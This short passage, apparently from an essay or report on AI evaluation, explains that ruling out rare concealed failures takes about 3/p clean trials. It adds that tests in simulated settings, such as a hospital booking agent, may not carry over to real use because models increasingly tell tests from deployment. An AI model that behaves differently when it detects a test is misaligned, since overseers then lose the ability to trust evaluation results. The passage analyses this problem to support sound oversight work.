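Very rare failures are much harder to measure. If trials are independent, inspectors need about 3/*p* trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*. A limit of one concealed failure per 1,000 tasks would therefore take about 3,000 trials, and a limit of one per 100,000 would take about 300,000. A company could run that many on a booking agent in a simulated hospital. But the result would apply to real hospitals only if the agent behaved the same way there, and models are getting better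 at telling tests from real use.
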